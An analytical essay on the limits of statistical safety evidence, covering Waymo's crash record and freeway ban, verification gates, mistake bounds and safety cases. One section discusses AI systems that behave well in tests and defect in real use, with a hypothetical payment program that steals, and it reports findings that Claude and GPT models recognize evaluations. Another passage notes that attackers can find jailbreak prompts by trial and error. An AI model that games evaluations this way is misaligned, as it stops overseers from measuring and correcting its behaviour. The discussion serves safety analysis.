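Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the company's count, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

This is enough driving to be informative about injuries. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and the cars had about 185. Chance alone could move a count of 185 by about 14% either way, so the 82% is accurate to within about 3 points, leaving aside any error in the human benchmark. But at the average human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, which is too few for a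 precise comparison.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends on what one counts. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May. Waymo made changes after that and gradually brought the rides back from late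 July. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The crash record could not have revealed this problem, partly because the loss counts only injury crashes. A car could drive into every closure it met and still keep its 82% figure, as long as it didn't hit anything.

Waymo's safety record also averages over different kinds of road. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas and began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared the cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, and if the June figures do the same, they provide little evidence about freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the data come from urban roads the company has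 mapped in advance. Even if the data fully represented freeways, closures would be a small part of them. If closures made up 0.1% of all miles, the overall injury rate could be 18% of the human average even if the rate inside closures were up to 180 times that average.

A generalization bound applies to one fixed predictor, but Waymo's 270 million miles were driven by a series of them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. For example, earlier miles can't show whether the changes made after May worked.

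Putting the cars into service also changes what they encounter. Sataua links to an August story about a San Francisco prankster who got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street, which nobody could have done with a test fleet that took no customers.

The incidents show that a specific hazard can last from May to November, through a repair meant to remove it, while the overall statistics remain excellent. Four cars that misread a situation and hit nothing don't change a crash rate averaged over 270 million miles. They also don't show that Waymo is worse than people on freeways, because people drive into closures too and a fair comparison would need both rates. If the low crash rate carries over to freeways, the ban sends some passengers back to more dangerous drivers.

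California will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Testing this directly is more practical than waiting to infer it from the crash rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no wrong entries, all with the current software and with closures as varied as real ones. It can collect these with little danger because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

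Reimer also thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. One reason to agree is the number of rides. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, so a failure on 1 ride in 10,000 would mean more than 50 failures a week, all attributed to one company.

### Proof over a declared operating domain

Formal verification is meant to avoid sampling altogether. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares it with classification for a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each change. It should accept useful changes indefinitely while keeping the total risk of accepting an unsafe one limited.

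A gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe runs into the arithmetic of repeated use. Suppose it must judge $N$ changes with a total risk budget $B$, meaning that its false-acceptance rates may add up to at most $B$. The best it can do is spend the budget evenly, at $B/N$ per change. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the number of safe changes it can accept is at most

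$$N\cdot\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With a million changes, a budget of 1 and curves one standard deviation apart, this comes to about 87. A verifier that can prove half of the changes safe accepts 500,000 and uses none of the budget.

In Scrivens's simplest verifier, engineers list the situations that a controller must handle and check that the current controller is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot always stays at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and moving its parameters by a distance of 1 shifts its path by at most 10 metres. Then any change smaller than 0.2 shifts the path by less than 2 metres and can't cause a collision in the listed situations. The verifier accepts those changes and rejects all others.

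The comparison is uneven because the classifier in the theorem receives only a summary of each change, in which safe and unsafe changes overlap, while the verifier receives the parameters themselves and a proven limit on what a small change can do. A classifier that also takes the distance from the verified controller as an input can apply the same rule with the same zero risk. The verifier's advantage therefore comes from the proven limit, which is hard to get for large networks.

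Scrivens's own test with the small language model GPT-2 illustrates this. It varied 147,456 trainable numbers, and all 50 sampled changes inside the accepted region were safe. But the limit on a change's effect was estimated with a fivefold safety factor, not proved. The test also counted a model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, so a model that fluently explained how to make a poison would pass.

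Verification therefore answers the objection that small error rates add up over many uses, because a system with an error rate of zero makes no errors however often it is used. It does little for the other premises. The proof covers only the declared operating domain, which Scrivens defines as a finite list of situations, so it doesn't cover a construction closure that nobody listed. Scrivens acknowledges that both kinds of gate need fresh validation when the domain changes, and replies that a classifier's guarantee is limited to its training distribution in the same way. The comparison is fair, but an engineer can read a list of situations and notice that something is missing, which is much harder with a distribution known only through a sample.

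### Systems that behave differently when tested

The discussion so far has assumed that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. GreaterWrong's *Distributional Shifts*, a wiki entry last edited in 2022, gives an argument for dropping that assumption. Wrong answers have no serious consequences during training, but some do in use. A system that can tell training from use could behave well until a wrong answer would do great damage. People who study AI risk call this a treacherous turn.

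Suppose two programs manage a company's payments. One always follows the rules, and the other follows them unless it sees signs that the money is real and the amount is large enough to be worth stealing. If no test contains those signs, both programs give identical answers, and every bound based on those answers sets the same limit on their error.

Formally this is a distribution shift, since the signs are part of the input and appear only in use. But it differs from the leaves in the biologists' nets, which turn up for reasons unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses. Here the bad behaviour depends on the same feature that separates tests from use, so a larger and more varied set of tests won't help if the system can still recognize all of them as tests.

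The wiki entry also argues that better theorems for changing distributions would not be enough. Solomonoff's predictor makes no i.i.d. assumption, but a hypothesis that imitates a harmless one makes the same predictions until the critical moment, so earlier data cannot distinguish the two.

A defender could answer that the deceptive program is longer, because it has to contain a rule for recognizing the critical moment. If that rule takes 20 bits, a preference for short programs gives the deceptive version about a millionth of the weight of the honest one. This is a good answer if deception is an extra part added to an honest program. It is weaker if the system behaves well under observation because doing so serves some other goal, since it might then need no separate rule. Nobody knows which description fits large neural networks better, and a bound computed from test answers can't settle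 it.

Recent evidence supports one part of the argument, that a model can recognize tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed a scenario in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

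Neither finding shows that a model behaves well because it has recognized a test. A lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests, and evaluators can't tell which from the rate alone. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real cases but never in tests that it recognizes. Evaluators will measure a rate of 0.1% if it recognizes 90% of tests, and zero if it recognizes all of them. In the second case, more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

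### Are mistake bounds out of reach?

Mistake bounds might help certify safety because they hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that an adversary picks. However, *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that people can't obtain such bounds for the safe responses of a language model.

Spelda and Stritecky treat writing a response as a series of yes-or-no predictions about whether each token belongs to the safe response. The lowest limit a learner can guarantee on its mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved, under a widely used conjecture about hard problems, that no fast algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, even when given a complete table of which tokens belong to which responses. Spelda and Stritecky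 conclude that someone who can only send prompts to the model, and doesn't already know the safe responses, can't predict how many mistakes it will make.

They consider this partly good news, because attackers face the same obstacle and so can't predictably break the model's safety training. The protection disappears when an attacker knows the safe response. They demonstrated this by giving GPT-4o and several other models a document that contained the preferred answer to a question, and correctly predicting how the models' replies would begin.

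The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Computing the dimension almost exactly is hard, but a looser limit on mistakes is easy to get. A learner that follows the majority makes at most 19 mistakes on a class of a million responses, whatever the dimension is. The hardness result also concerns the worst possible classes, and an actual model's safe responses may not form one of them. Even a known mistake bound would be of limited use here, because it assumes that someone corrects the learner after every prediction, which doesn't happen while a deployed model writes a reply.

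The reassurance about attackers is even weaker, because an attacker doesn't need to calculate how many mistakes the model could make. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can find it by trial and error. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite earlier work that automated the search for such prompts.

### Bounds inside a safety case

Defenders of generalization bounds can say that none of these objections disproves the theorems. Each describes the failure of a premise that researchers usually state when they prove a bound. On this view, the mistake is to treat a single number as a whole argument for safety. Engineers in other fields write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment, with evidence for every step. A bound can be the evidence for one step, while limits on where the system operates, monitoring and a fallback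 support the others.

Waymo presents its own figures this way. It calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and says the methods in its safety case determine whether the cars are ready. A formal review with published acceptance criteria comes before deployment.

In an invented example, a delivery robot has a certified failure rate of 1 in 100,000 trips within its operating domain. On 1% of trips, it encounters something outside that domain. A monitor detects 99% of those cases and makes the robot stop, but stopping fails once in 1,000 times. To be cautious, the engineers count every missed case as a failure.

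| Source of failure | Trips affected, per million | Failure rate | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors inside the domain | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar cases that the monitor misses | 100 | Assumed certain | 100 |
| Stops that go wrong | 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The total is about 120 failures per million trips, and the certified part accounts for only 10 of them. Making the certificate ten times stricter would lower the total to about 111. If the monitor caught 90% of unfamiliar cases instead of 99%, the total would rise to about 1,020.

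The bound is useful within a safety case, but it may cover only a little of the risk. In the example, the share of unfamiliar cases and the monitor's miss rate matter most. No sample from inside the domain can supply either figure, and detection theory offers no general guarantee for the miss rate. Engineers have to estimate the miss rate from deliberately unfamiliar tests, incident reports and judgment, and say how much they trust the estimate.

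The same approach changes what a long test drive can show. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a paper that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand, so the useful question is how much the driving adds. Suppose a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles if its design works as intended and 2 if it has a serious flaw. After 100 million miles without a death, engineers who were 90% sure of the design can be 98% sure, while engineers who were 50% sure can be only 87% sure. The co-author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one. The calculation also leaves out any flaw that appears only on roads where the car hasn't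 yet driven.

The freeway ban can count as an example of a safety case working. Regulators noticed a hazard outside the crash statistics and restricted the cars to the roads where their record was strongest before anyone was hurt. This kind of monitoring depends on failures that give some warning, as the harmless incidents in May did, and it would get no warning from a system that behaves well until it can gain something by failing.
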